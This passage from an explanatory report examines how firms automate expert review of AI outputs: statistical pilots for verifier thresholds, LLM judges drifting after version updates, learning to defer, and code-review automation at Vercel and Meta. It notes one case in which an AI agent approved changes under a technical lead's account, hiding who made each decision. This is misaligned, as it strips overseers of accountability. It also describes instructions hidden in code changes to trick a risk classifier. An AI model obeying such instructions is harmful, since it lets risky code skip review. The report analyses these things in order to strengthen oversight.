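| At least 0.95, three times in a row | 82.10% | 7.43% |
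| At least 0.90, five times in a row | 81.60% | 6.74% |
| At least 0.95, five times in a row | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| 1.00 once within ten rounds (the pilots' choice) | 25.00% | 1.20% |
| 1.00, three times in a row | 1.30% | 0% |
| 1.00, five times in a row | 0.10% | 0% |

The four rules that automate the most exceed the 5% limit, and the other two that don't use verdicts automate almost nothing. The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to guess that one perfect score is enough. An operator who guessed this would have automated 25% without any verdicts, but would have lacked the pilot's evidence that the rule is safe.

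The table also shows that an operator who could accept a 6% error rate might automate three times as much. But the extra answers released would be wrong more often than the average error rate suggests. In 1,000 questions, the pilots' choice releases 250 answers with 3 errors, while the rule with an error rate of 5.72% releases 769 with 44. The extra 519 answers include 41 errors, a rate of about 8%. Under the cost rule, the operator should compare that 8% with the break-even error rate before loosening the threshold.

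The pilots needed so many verdicts partly because they tested several thresholds at once. Nearly all questions produced a passing answer at 0.90 and 0.95, but only a quarter did at 1.00, so only about 120 of the first 1,000 verdicts applied to the strictest threshold. With so few, a single error was usually enough to prevent approval. If the operator had tested only the 1.00 threshold, 200 verdicts would have been enough to approve the ten-round rule about nine times in ten, assuming a true error rate of 1.2%. The operator would have to choose that threshold beforehand, for example from a small trial on separate cases.

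Even a pilot that collects 5,000 verdicts can save expert time overall if the volume of tasks is high enough. If judging an answer takes an expert as long as handling a task, a rule that automates 25% of tasks will have saved as much time as the verdicts took once 20,000 tasks have come in. It takes fewer tasks if the pilot uses live ones that experts would have handled anyway.

On 1,676 especially hard questions, no pilot approved any rule at the 5% limit, even with 800 verdicts. The rule with a threshold of 1.00 and ten rounds was wrong only 1.5% of the time on the questions set aside for the pilots, but too few verdicts applied to it for any pilot to approve it. At a 10% limit, 22 of 30 pilots approved it after 800 verdicts.

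Cho and Sun graded these answers using the benchmark's reference answers and an improved grading program, not a panel of financial experts. They then had OpenAI's Codex check the results against the original reports, and a researcher settled unclear cases. This review changed the grade of more than half of the 84,950 answers, nearly always from wrong to right. The reviewing model and the verifier both came from OpenAI, so they may miss the same errors, and the true error rates could be higher than reported.

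### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the experts' judgments to be correct, because errors they miss weaken it, as in an audit. The pilot tasks must also be a random sample of the tasks the system will handle later, so a pilot run in a quiet month provides no guarantee for invoices that arrive at the end of the financial year. The guarantee applies only to the average across tasks, so high-stakes kinds of task still need their own tests.

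The tasks must be independent of one another, but answers to the same task needn't be. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) show the risk of treating related answers as independent. They studied AI judges that decide whether software agents have completed their tasks. In one dataset, agents made eight attempts at each of 32 tasks, and attempts at the same task usually succeeded or failed together. With an error limit of 20%, a standard test that treated every attempt as independent allowed 98% of the judgments to be automated. When Gan and colleagues redrew the set of tasks at random, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the draws, although the test was meant to hold this to 5%.

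Using only one attempt per task avoids the problem but left too little data to approve any automation. Gan and colleagues instead resample whole tasks to estimate how much the error rate varies. This approximate method still approved 30% to 84% automation where the judge was good enough. The danger may be smaller than the 17.5% suggests, since the standard test remained reliable in simulations modelled on the same dataset. The invoice firm could do the equivalent by resampling whole suppliers.

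Hegazy and colleagues offer a different guarantee for the same kind of workflow. They use past runs in which every attempt has a verdict, and decide from the verifier's recent scores whether the current answer is good enough. Their method limits the share of accepted answers that are wrong, averaged over many pilots and runs. An unlucky pilot could therefore produce a rule that exceeds the limit, as long as rules from other pilots stay far enough below it. Cho and Sun's version suits an operator who will run one pilot and use the result for months.

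### After a model update

The guarantee also requires the generator, verifier and their instructions to stay fixed, because the same threshold may release quite different answers after an update.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how much scores can change between older and newer versions of three AI models judging the same machine-learning research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient, while the new Gemma may have been slightly stricter. The new Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. If an operator had kept the top 30% of proposals, the three updates would have changed 37%, 39% and 59% of the selection.

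Adjusting the threshold can repair only the simplest of these changes, in which every score moves by the same amount. If the new verifier ranks answers differently, no adjustment restores the old selection. If it gives nearly all answers the same score, no threshold is useful. Zhang and Yang suggest checking which case applies before the new version goes into use, by requesting about 200 scores for a small set of reference items.

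*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes a similar problem in essay marking. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have lowered the same essays' scores by 133 points. Adjusting the scores with 100 human-marked essays removed that drop on average. But scores can be right on average and still lead to wrong decisions at a threshold. In another test, the harshest of the cheaper models still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark after this kind of adjustment.

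The safe course is to repeat the pilot after every update. Jarmak notes that vendors can replace a model without changing its public name, and advises storing the threshold and the grader's version with each case. Because the operator may not know about an update, audit sampling also has to continue. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes how AI-generated labels can help detect a decline sooner from a small sample.

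For some systems, a smaller check is enough when the model is updated. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, runs the old and new models on the same cases and asks people to judge only the cases where the models' outputs differ. Where the outputs are identical, both are right or both are wrong, so if the models disagree on 1% of cases, the update can't raise the error rate by more than one percentage point. In Balachandran's tests, 56% of harmless updates needed no human verdicts. Where verdicts were needed, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for judging a random selection. The operator has to add any permitted increase in errors to the error rate approved in the pilot. The guarantee covers only outputs that can be marked right or wrong against a fixed answer, so it suits invoice amounts better than rewritten paragraphs.

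### Abstaining classifiers and learning to defer

Researchers have studied when a machine should decline to answer since at least 1970, when Chow analysed the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and how often it abstains. If abstaining carries a fixed loss, the classifier should abstain whenever the expected loss from answering is higher, which is the cost rule with a perfect reviewer.

Learning to defer also accounts for the expert's mistakes. The classifier should hand over a case when the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right. Suppose software is 85% sure of its reading of a scan, and doctors get 80% of similar scans right. A fixed threshold of 90% would send the scan to a doctor and lower the expected accuracy, but a well-trained deferral rule would leave it with the software. Sometimes the expert also has information the software lacks, as *Calibrated Learning to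 Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) assumes. For example, a doctor may have examined the patient.

The usual approach trains the classifier and the deferral rule together. Training algorithms improve a model in small steps, but the number of errors changes in jumps, so the algorithms need a smooth substitute for the error count. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed one for problems with many possible answers. It leads to the ideal rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extend such methods to a choice among several experts.

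Learning to defer is designed to minimize the total errors of the person and the machine, but it doesn't by itself limit the error rate among the cases the machine keeps. It also requires examples of the experts' decisions and a model that the operator can train. Cho and Sun's method works with models bought from a vendor, but it treats the expert as always right, so it will send the hardest tasks to experts even if they do worse on them than the AI.

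The statistical idea comes from *Learn then Test* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021). They test every candidate setting on labelled data, correct for the number of tests, and let the user choose any setting that passes. Cho and Sun add a way to collect the labels when the system's own rules determine which answer an expert should judge.

Many operators set thresholds more informally. Meta, for example, relies largely on operating experience. Zhu and colleagues propose choosing the threshold for battery records from a curve of error rate against automation rate, but their paper shows no measured curve. Unless the analysis corrects for the number of thresholds tried, the one that looks best may do so only by chance.

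### Ranking cases for review in FOLIO and MALLS

An operator with a fixed amount of expert time may care more about which cases to check first. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, examined two datasets that researchers use to test whether AI can translate English into formal logic. Two reviewers found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 FOLIO entries (42.5%) and 42 of 100 MALLS entries. For example, one MALLS sentence states that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. The original formula reversed the condition, so it meant that every relaxing vacation includes both.

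Brunello and colleagues then had a language model classify each original formula as right, wrong or uncertain, and propose a replacement for any it didn't accept. People would check unreadable outputs first, then the uncertain cases, then the formulas marked wrong, then those marked right. With the best model, Gemma 4, people had to review about 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS to reach 90% accuracy. They would have had to review 76% of the original datasets if they had checked them in random order.

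The ranking doesn't account for all of this difference, because the model's replacements had already corrected many formulas before the review. A fairer comparison is to review formulas that the model wrote from scratch, in random order. That took 61% for FOLIO and 29% for MALLS, so the new procedure still saved a lot of work. The savings are probably smaller in practice, because the experiment simulated a reviewer who never makes mistakes, while the two real reviewers initially disagreed about the correctness of 9.1% of the FOLIO formulas and 7% of the MALLS formulas.

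The model also over-corrected. On a control set of 213 correct formulas, it and two weaker models lowered accuracy by up to 5%. Brunello and colleagues advise testing a new model on a small set of labelled cases to check that it rarely rejects correct formulas before using it on other data.

About half of the formulas in each dataset were marked right, and more than 97% of those were correct. For MALLS, that group contains only about 50 formulas, too few to justify releasing it without review under a 5% error limit. A single rule needs 59 verdicts with no errors to show with 95% confidence that it meets that limit, so 50 would fall short even if all were correct.

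## Vercel: removing mandatory review from low-risk code changes in three phases

Vercel, a web hosting company, stopped requiring human approval before low-risk code changes merge. It relied on a silent trial, labels that engineers could dispute, and a count of reverts, which is lighter evidence than the expert verdict that Cho and Sun's pilot requires on every answer the workflow would release. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes the rollout in one large code repository, which holds Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages, customer dashboards and internal tools. Vercel sells the software that approves the changes, Vercel Agent, to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to report success.

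### Approval without comment

The repository receives over 400 code changes a week, and a person used to have to approve every one. Changes took an average of 29 hours to go from ready for review to merged. Vercel found that reviewers had approved more than half of past changes without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes.

Such figures are common. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites earlier research in which 64.7% of code changes drew no comments and 18% got little more than "looks good to me".

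Reviewers may also become less strict as they review more AI-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes by AI agents in public GitHub projects during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest, and the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The approval rate for human-written changes fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

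Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers stop looking closely after many good changes. But they didn't measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the period. If the code got better, careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) found in the same data that the remaining comments were as specific and varied as before, which is some evidence against a general loss of care.

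*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of volume more directly. It tracked 196,212 code changes between January 2024 and April 2026 at a software company whose management had told engineers to double their output with AI. The number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The main attraction of Vercel's approach is that it chose which changes would lose careful review, which nobody at the company in the study seems to have done.

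### How the classifier sorts changes

Vercel uses Google's Gemini model to label each change as high or low risk, based on its title, description and edited lines. High-risk changes affect logins, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure. Low-risk changes include styling, documentation, tests, reorganised code and features still switched off.

The model has to copy out the relevant lines, then explain its reasoning, then give the label. This order is meant to make it base the label on the code rather than on a reassuring title. If the model finds no evidence of risk, it chooses "low". Vercel has tuned it to err towards "high" in other cases, since a needless review does less harm than a dangerous change that nobody checks. The model labels 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk, compared with 0.2% of styling changes.

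Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files always counts as high risk, and a person must approve changes to protected folders, which Vercel lists in a file along with their owners. Each assessment costs about five cents.

The label indicates how much damage a change could do, not whether the code is correct. Some errors also can't be seen in the edited lines alone. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, describes one example. Intercom's AI reviewer objected to a one-line change in the wording of a message, and the engineers assumed the reviewer was wrong, but the new wording contradicted a check elsewhere in the code. A classifier that reads only the edit would probably label such a change low risk.

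Intercom's reviewer found the contradiction because it follows a change's effects through the rest of the code. It also checks that the edit matches its description, and it does not approve large changes. Vercel relies more on tests and on its ability to undo a release. However, Vercel's own *Agent responsibly* warns that AI-written code can pass every test and still contain a database query that reads every row in the live system. It recommends releasing each change to a fraction of visitors first and reversing it automatically if performance drops.

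### From silent trial to automatic approval

Vercel introduced the classifier in three phases:

1. The classifier labelled every change, but the labels had no effect, and people still had to approve everything. Vercel compared the labels with its own judgments and spent about three weeks adjusting the instructions until they were accurate enough.
2. Vercel Agent posted each label and its reasoning as a comment on the change, where engineers could dispute it.
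3. Vercel Agent approved low-risk changes automatically. Engineers could still ask for a review, and high-risk changes still needed one.

The first phase tested only the labels. People were still reviewing every change, so Vercel couldn't measure how many errors would get through without them. It could, however, have directly estimated what it would lose by removing review, by counting how often a reviewer's comment on a change labelled low risk led the author to fix a real fault. Any firm can make this count from old reviews before it starts a rollout.

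Each label came with an "Incorrect?" link. Clicking it recorded the dispute and alerted the team, which added the change to the classifier's test set if it agreed that the label was wrong. This is a good use of disagreements, but the sample may be skewed. Authors have a reason to dispute a high-risk label on a harmless change, because they have to wait for a reviewer, but less reason to dispute a low-risk label that lets them merge a risky change at once. If the test set fills up with harmless changes that were labeled high-risk, adjusting the classifier to pass it could make the labels too permissive. Checking a random sample of low-risk labels would correct for this.

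### Stopping conditions

Before the experiment, Vercel decided that it would end if any of three things happened:

- The revert rate rose above 5.1%, three times the baseline of 1.7%.
- The number of rollbacks, in which engineers return the live site to an earlier version, rose above 7.2 a week, also three times the baseline.
- The team's opinion of the experiment turned negative.

Setting limits in advance is sensible because a team already used to faster merges will be tempted to explain away bad results. But the revert limit was far too loose to protect low-risk changes. Suppose the 1.7% revert rate covered all changes and half of them now skipped review. Engineers would have had to revert about 7% of the unreviewed changes before the overall rate reached the 5.1% limit for stopping the experiment. That is 18 times the 0.39% rate for low-risk changes that people did review.

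Vercel also judged the results against a much stricter limit, which it doesn't list among the stopping conditions. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the revert rate among unreviewed changes had to be below 1%. With 671 changes, this allowed at most one revert. A firm copying the rollout should use a limit like this to decide when to stop, since it applies to the changes that are no longer reviewed.

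### The results

Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and 2 of the 513 that still received one. Half of the unreviewed changes merged within 0.5 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for reviewed ones. Vercel also compared the repository before and after the rollout:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to merge | 29 hours | 10.9 hours |
| Wait for a first review of large high-risk changes | 24.7 hours | 9.0 hours |
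| Changes per reviewer per week | 13 | just over 5 |
| High-risk changes approved superficially | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| High-risk changes where a reviewer raised a security concern | 6.3% | 27.2% |
| Rollbacks per week | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Vercel reports that 58% of all changes now merge without a human reviewer, but its detailed counts imply a lower share for the period they cover. The 671 unreviewed changes were 57% of the 1,184 low-risk changes, and high-risk changes always need a human reviewer.

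The shorter wait for high-risk reviews is a benefit if it lasts, because reviewing those changes can prevent the most harm. It is less clear whether the reviews improved. Vercel argues that engineers with fewer changes to check review each one more thoroughly, yet the share of superficial approvals barely changed. The difference amounts to about one of the 261 high-risk changes it studied. Reviewers raised security concerns four times as often, but they may have found more problems or may have repeated the risks that Vercel Agent had just named in its warning. Counting how many of those concerns led to code changes would help distinguish these explanations.

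### What no reverts in 671 can show

Vercel calculates that 671 changes without a revert are compatible with a true revert rate of up to about 0.6% (the 3/n rule gives 0.45%). At 200 unreviewed changes a week, 0.6% would mean roughly one revert a week. That is acceptable in exchange for faster merges when the error is a styling mistake that an engineer can undo in minutes.

The comparison with reviewed changes is weaker evidence. Vercel calls the 513 reviewed changes a control group, but engineers chose which changes to have reviewed. They probably asked for help with the ones they were unsure about, so the unreviewed changes may have been safer from the start. Even if changes had been assigned to review at random, two reverts would be too few to show much. If review had no effect, both would still fall in the reviewed group about one time in five. The engineers' choice also affects the merge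 times, since they are more likely to skip review for a quick fix.

This weakens the claim that review makes no difference to low-risk changes, but it also supports keeping review optional. Engineers know things about their own changes that the classifier doesn't, so a request for review may be a useful warning. A firm that banned voluntary reviews to save more time couldn't expect to match Vercel's clean record.

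Vercel could remove the selection problem by requiring review for a random half of low-risk changes and letting the rest merge without it. However, reverts are so rare that detecting a doubling from 0.4% to 0.8% would take about 6,000 changes in each half, or many months of work. Comparing the faults that experts later find in a sample from each half would be quicker, because those faults are likely to be more common than reverts.

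Errors are likely to be more common than reverts, because a revert happens only if someone notices an error and undoes the change instead of fixing it. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the revert rate stayed flat while careful review declined, and they warn that reverts do not capture defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Trail of Bits likewise confirmed regressions in its merged patches by going back over them. Some faults also take longer to appear than Vercel's experiment can have allowed for. *Agent responsibly* gives the example of temporary storage whose contents never expire, so it grows unnoticed until the database fails. Vercel's clean record is good evidence that unreviewed changes rarely caused obvious trouble soon after release, but much weaker evidence that they contained few errors.

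### Risky changes that get through

The classifier fails to label about 8% of security changes as high risk. If the repository received 20 security changes a week, one or two could merge without review, unless they affected a protected folder. The low average revert rate doesn't show that this is safe, because a single bad change to a login page could do more harm than hundreds of styling errors.

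A firm should therefore use fixed rules to require review of security code, and use the classifier to find what those rules miss. Vercel's list of protected folders requires that review, provided the list is complete. Vercel's size rule is too loose, since a change to 99 files can still qualify for automatic approval. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) describes stricter rules at the software company Tealium, which flags any change that exceeds 1,000 lines, edits a file without tests or alters a database's structure. Software can apply all three rules without a language model.

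An attacker might also try to fool the classifier by hiding instructions in a change. Vercel strips out invisible characters, never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors, and lets the model only choose a label. If the model gives no valid answer, the change goes to a person. Phamous and colleagues say that a successful attack would, at worst, get one low-risk change approved. This understates the danger, because an attacker would try to get a high-risk change labelled low-risk. The precautions make that harder, but someone who took over a trusted engineer's account could still attempt it.

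The one rollback that followed an incident involved a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had correctly labelled it high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it. Human approval is therefore not enough to make high-risk changes safe, and a firm should also release them gradually or ask for a second reviewer.

Neither company reports how many outages its reviewers prevented, so this incident does not show that human review is useless. The same problem applies to Intercom's argument that people had approved all the product changes that caused its past outages. When every change needs a person's approval, any change that causes an outage will have been approved, however good the reviewers are.

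### Was mandatory review "theater"?

Phamous and colleagues conclude that "mandatory review was already theater" because 52% of reviews produced nothing. They are right that a required approval can become a formality, sometimes given without looking at the change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined 263 merges at a financial software startup where every change needed approval from someone other than its author. In 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an AI agent using the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded these approvals as the lead's, and nobody could later tell which decisions he had made himself. Vercel's system is better in this respect because its records show that software approved the change.

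But a review without comments may still have been a proper review. A careful reviewer may have nothing to add to a correct change, and five minutes is long enough to read a small styling edit. The reviews that did produce comments also count against the claim. Even after review became optional, about 30% of the 513 reviewed low-risk changes received comments, or roughly 150. Reviewers formally asked for corrections on 0.9% of low-risk changes. If that percentage includes unreviewed changes, it comes to about 11 changes, or 2% of those reviewed. Some of these requests may have stopped errors from reaching the live site.

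Reviews also have benefits that counting reverts doesn't capture. According to research cited in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, about 75% of review comments concern matters such as readability, naming and structure. Without these comments, the code may keep working but become harder to change. Engineers may also take more care when they expect a colleague to look at their code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites experiments in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. An engineer who merges alone is still accountable for the result, and may still take that care if the firm makes the responsibility clear.

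Vercel can justify its decision without the claim about theater. Suppose 0.6% of low-risk changes are wrong, and a review catches 60% of errors and takes 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Review is then worth its cost under the cost rule only if the average error costs more than about $7,000. Most errors in styling or documentation cost far less. The sign-up pages are a possible exception, since a badly placed button could turn away customers for weeks before anyone noticed.

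The calculation depends heavily on how many errors nobody reverts. If unreverted errors are nine times as common as reverted ones, 6% of changes are wrong, and review pays once the average error costs about $700. Vercel tracks reverts, rollbacks and the classifier's accuracy every week, but it doesn't describe a random audit of the unreviewed code. If an engineer examined 20 of those changes a week for half an hour each, the audit would take ten hours a week and cover 300 changes in 15 weeks. If the engineer found no errors in that sample, the true error rate would likely be below about 1%, including errors that users hadn't noticed.

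A firm that isn't ready to stop requiring human approval can use the labels to direct its reviewers' attention. At Cortex, the software company where Buenahora works, an AI reviewer can request revisions to a code change but can't approve it. It recommends how much effort a person should spend on each change, and a person approves every one. This keeps someone responsible for noticing what the AI misses. However, authors still have to wait for approval, and reviewers may approve a change marked "minimal effort" without reading it.

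## Meta: automatic approval earned source by source

Meta lets software approve and merge some code changes that no person has read. While Vercel's classifier sorts changes by what they edit, Meta also considers where a change came from and how earlier changes from the same source turned out.

SapFix, one of the company's first automatic bug fixers, could not merge a fix until an engineer accepted it. *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz*, published in 2018 when Meta was still called Facebook, describes how the tool repaired crashes in Android apps. SapFix could undo the change that had introduced the bug, apply a template taken from engineers' past fixes, or try small edits to the statement that crashed. It then tested whether the program compiled, whether the crash was gone and whether a new one had appeared.

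Facebook's *Getafix* describes a companion tool that learned fixes by grouping thousands of engineers' past edits into patterns, such as checking that an object exists before using it. In a trial on about 2,000 warnings that an object might not exist, Getafix produced a patch that compiled and silenced the warning 53% of the time. In a separate test on about 200 small bugs that engineers had already fixed, its first suggestion exactly matched the engineer's fix about 25% of the time. Some of the other suggestions may have been just as good, but no one could tell which ones from a silenced warning alone, so someone still had to read them.

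### More code than people could review

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, while the changes that people merged roughly doubled in size. They attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which approves and merges low-risk changes and sends the rest to people.

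Many of the machine-written changes come from RACER, an AI tool for routine edits. Each type of edit has a runbook, a prewritten prompt for a job such as removing unused code or moving to a newer framework. To delete a function that nothing else seems to use, for example, RACER makes the edit in an isolated copy of the code, runs its own checks and submits the change.

### From submission to merge

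RADAR first checks whether the runbook has qualified for automatic merging. If it hasn't, a person reviews the change as usual. RADAR then applies fixed exclusions, which require no judgment. It does not merge changes to open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on companies' financial reporting), or code for which Meta requires extra reviews.

If the deletion passes, RADAR checks its Diff Risk Score, an estimate of how likely the change is to cause a failure in a live service. Meta first used the score to relax code freezes, which are periods, such as the holiday season, when engineers can normally merge only urgent changes. According to Meta (2025), during one event in 2024 engineers merged over 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked.

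Meta trained the language model behind the score on past changes, labelled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if they hadn't. The model reads a change and predicts its label, and the score is the probability it gives to "1", as Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues explain in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) reports that such models caught 1.05 to 1.52 times as many incident-causing changes as an earlier statistical model. RADAR ranks changes by this score. A change from a trusted runbook must be among the safest 50%, and one from any other runbook among the safest 20%.

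A low score doesn't quite mean that a change is safe to merge unreviewed. Code at Meta normally went through human review, so the model learned which changes rarely cause incidents after review. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical version in which the number of reviewers was one of the three most important predictors. If reviewers used to catch the occasional bad deletion, deletions would get lower risk scores than they should without review.

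A second language model then reads the code itself. It sorts every edit into categories, some of them safe, such as removing unused code, formatting, documenting and adding tests. It also looks for risk signals, including bugs, security holes, slow code and large structural changes. The change passes only if every edit falls into a safe category, the model finds no risk signal and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single risk signal sends the change to a person, even if the model's confidence is 10.

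The confidence requirement may be the weakest of these conditions. If Meta's model is as overconfident as the ones Margondai and colleagues discuss, nearly every change will reach 8, and the risk signals will do most of the filtering. Adams and colleagues don't report how many changes the confidence score stops, or how often a change that scores 8 is wrong.

The change also has to pass automatic tests. These are good at catching a bad deletion if the remaining code calls the function directly, because the program won't build or a test will fail. They can miss a bad deletion if the program looks up the function by name at run time and no test covers that case.

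Finally, RADAR waits before merging, and a person can reject the change during the delay. If no one does, the change merges, so the delay protects users only if someone checks the change. At 2,000 changes a day, the most Meta allows a runbook, spending one minute on each would take more than 33 hours a day. The delay is more useful when an engineer has already noticed a problem with a runbook and wants to stop the changes still waiting. Adams and colleagues don't report how long the delay is or how many changes people reject during it.

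### Earning and losing autonomy

A runbook qualifies for automatic approval based on its record over the previous 60 days. It must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers, and merged a minimum number of changes. Meta hasn't published the thresholds for the last three conditions.

A qualified runbook starts with a low daily cap, which can be as little as 10 changes. With a good record, the cap can rise to 2,000. Meta also keeps a list of trusted runbooks, which get the looser risk threshold. Other sources have their own conditions:

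| Source of the change | What has to qualify beforehand | Usual risk threshold | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformation, with no AI | The rule that makes the edits | None | No |
| AI-generated transformation | Its configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| Ordinary runbook | Its 60-day record | Safest 20% | Yes |
| Trusted runbook | Its 60-day record | Safest 50% | Yes |
| Human author | Job or experience, and an on-call team | Safest 5% | Yes |

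A fixed transformation, such as renaming a function everywhere it occurs, makes the same edit every time, so Meta checks the rule once. Each organisation within Meta can change its thresholds. One has loosened the risk threshold for machine-written changes so far that it effectively relies on the language model's review.

The caps matter because a short record is weak evidence about incidents at a much larger volume. Suppose a runbook has merged 10 changes a day for 60 days without an incident. By the 3/n rule, those 600 changes are compatible with an incident rate of up to 0.5%. That is at most one incident every 20 days at 10 changes a day, but up to 10 incidents a day at 2,000 changes a day. Meta could safely raise the cap in steps. After 60 clean days at any volume, doubling the cap would put the upper limit on the incident rate at one every 10 days, and another 60 clean days would bring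 it back to one every 20.

Even this is optimistic, because all of a runbook's changes come from the same prompt, so they aren't independent, just as invoices on one supplier's template aren't. A runbook that has only edited one team's code may fail the first time it edits another team's.

While people approve every change, their rejections are the best guide to what would happen without review. A clean incident record is harder to interpret, since reviewers may have stopped the changes that would have caused incidents. Once a runbook's changes merge automatically, people mainly see those RADAR turns down, which is the selective labels problem again. After 60 days, the older verdicts have dropped out of the record. A runbook that had become slightly worse could then keep its status until someone reverted a change or a service failed. Meta could avoid this by sending reviewers a random 1%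 of each runbook's eligible changes, or 20 a day for the busiest runbooks.

A single incident disqualifies a runbook from automatic approval until 60 days have passed without another, and too many reverts or rejections also disqualify it. RADAR may therefore block one runbook and let another continue even if both make identical edits. Meta can also pause a type of automation after an incident, and it permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that edit sensitive code. It also bars any runbook with certain words in its name, such as "test", because a faulty change to the tests could hide other faults.

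The rule on incidents is strictest for the busiest runbooks. If one change in 100,000 causes an incident, a runbook that merges 2,000 changes a day has about a 70% chance of losing its status within 60 days, while one that merges 10 a day has a 0.6% chance. That seems right, since the busier runbook does 200 times as much damage. But the rule depends on engineers tracing each incident to the change that caused it, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can blame the wrong runbook when several changes merge close together. The faulty runbook then keeps merging changes.

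Adams and colleagues don't mention a rule that restarts the count when Meta edits a runbook's prompt or replaces the model behind RACER. The count should restart after either change, because the existing record shows only how the old version performed.

### A separate route for human authors

For code that people submit, RADAR first replaces approval beforehand with review afterward. Authors qualify if they are software engineers, data engineers or data scientists, or have merged more than ten changes in the past year. They must also belong to an on-call rotation, in which engineers take turns responding when a service fails. Interns must wait 60 days.

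The change then goes through exclusions, tests and a language-model review, and by default it must be among the safest 5%. If it passes, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If the change also meets RADAR's stricter criteria, which Meta hasn't published, nobody has to review it. Authors can always choose to wait for a reviewer.

A trusted runbook gets a threshold of 50%, while an engineer gets 5%. A runbook repeats one kind of edit, so its record is a fair guide to its next change. An engineer's record is a weaker guide, because the same person might fix a typo in the morning and rewrite a payment system in the afternoon.

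The idea has spread outside Meta in a narrower form. In May 2026, the maintainers of PyTorch, open-source software for building AI models, announced plans for their own version of RADAR (PyTorch, 2026). They limited it to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files being edited, because they think the system depends on trust in the author. At the time, they still required a person to review AI-generated code before it entered the main repository. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the tool, GreenLight, now approves maintainers' own changes.

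### The safety record

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, at a rate of up to 25,000 a day, and merged 331,720 of them (62%). Their revert rate was one third that of other changes, and their incident rate was one fiftieth. In statistical tests, differences this large were very unlikely to arise by chance.

They published only these ratios, not the rates, so an outsider can't apply the cost rule. Even a small rate can mean many errors at this scale. If Meta reverted 1.7% of its other changes, as Vercel did before its rollout, a third of that rate would still mean about 3,000 reverts.

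The ratios also include all the changes RADAR reviewed, even the 38% it didn't merge. If none of those ever merged, they couldn't cause a revert or an incident, so including them lowers the rates. In that case, the revert rate for merged changes alone would be about 54% of the rate for other changes instead of 33%, and the incident rate would be one thirty-first instead of one fiftieth. If people later merged some of the 38%, the figures reflect their decisions as well as RADAR's.

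Selection is a bigger problem. RADAR merges changes because they look unlikely to cause trouble, so they should have fewer reverts and incidents whoever reviews them. In historical data from Mockus and colleagues, the riskiest 27.3% of changes accounted for 60.8% of outages. The other 72.7% therefore caused outages at about a quarter of the riskiest group's rate, even though Meta's usual practice was to have people review both groups. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of incidents, so the rest have about one thirteenth of the riskiest group's incident rate.

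RADAR is more selective than either example, because it also excludes sensitive code and accepts mostly simple edits. At Vercel, too, the low-risk changes that people reviewed had less than a quarter of the earlier overall revert rate. Selection alone could therefore explain the figure of one fiftieth.

Removing the human reviewer may have caused harm despite the low ratio. If the changes that RADAR merges would have had one hundredth of the usual incident rate with a human reviewer, then removing the reviewer doubled their incident rate. Alternatively, the language model may catch faults that people miss, in which case RADAR made these changes safer. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities.

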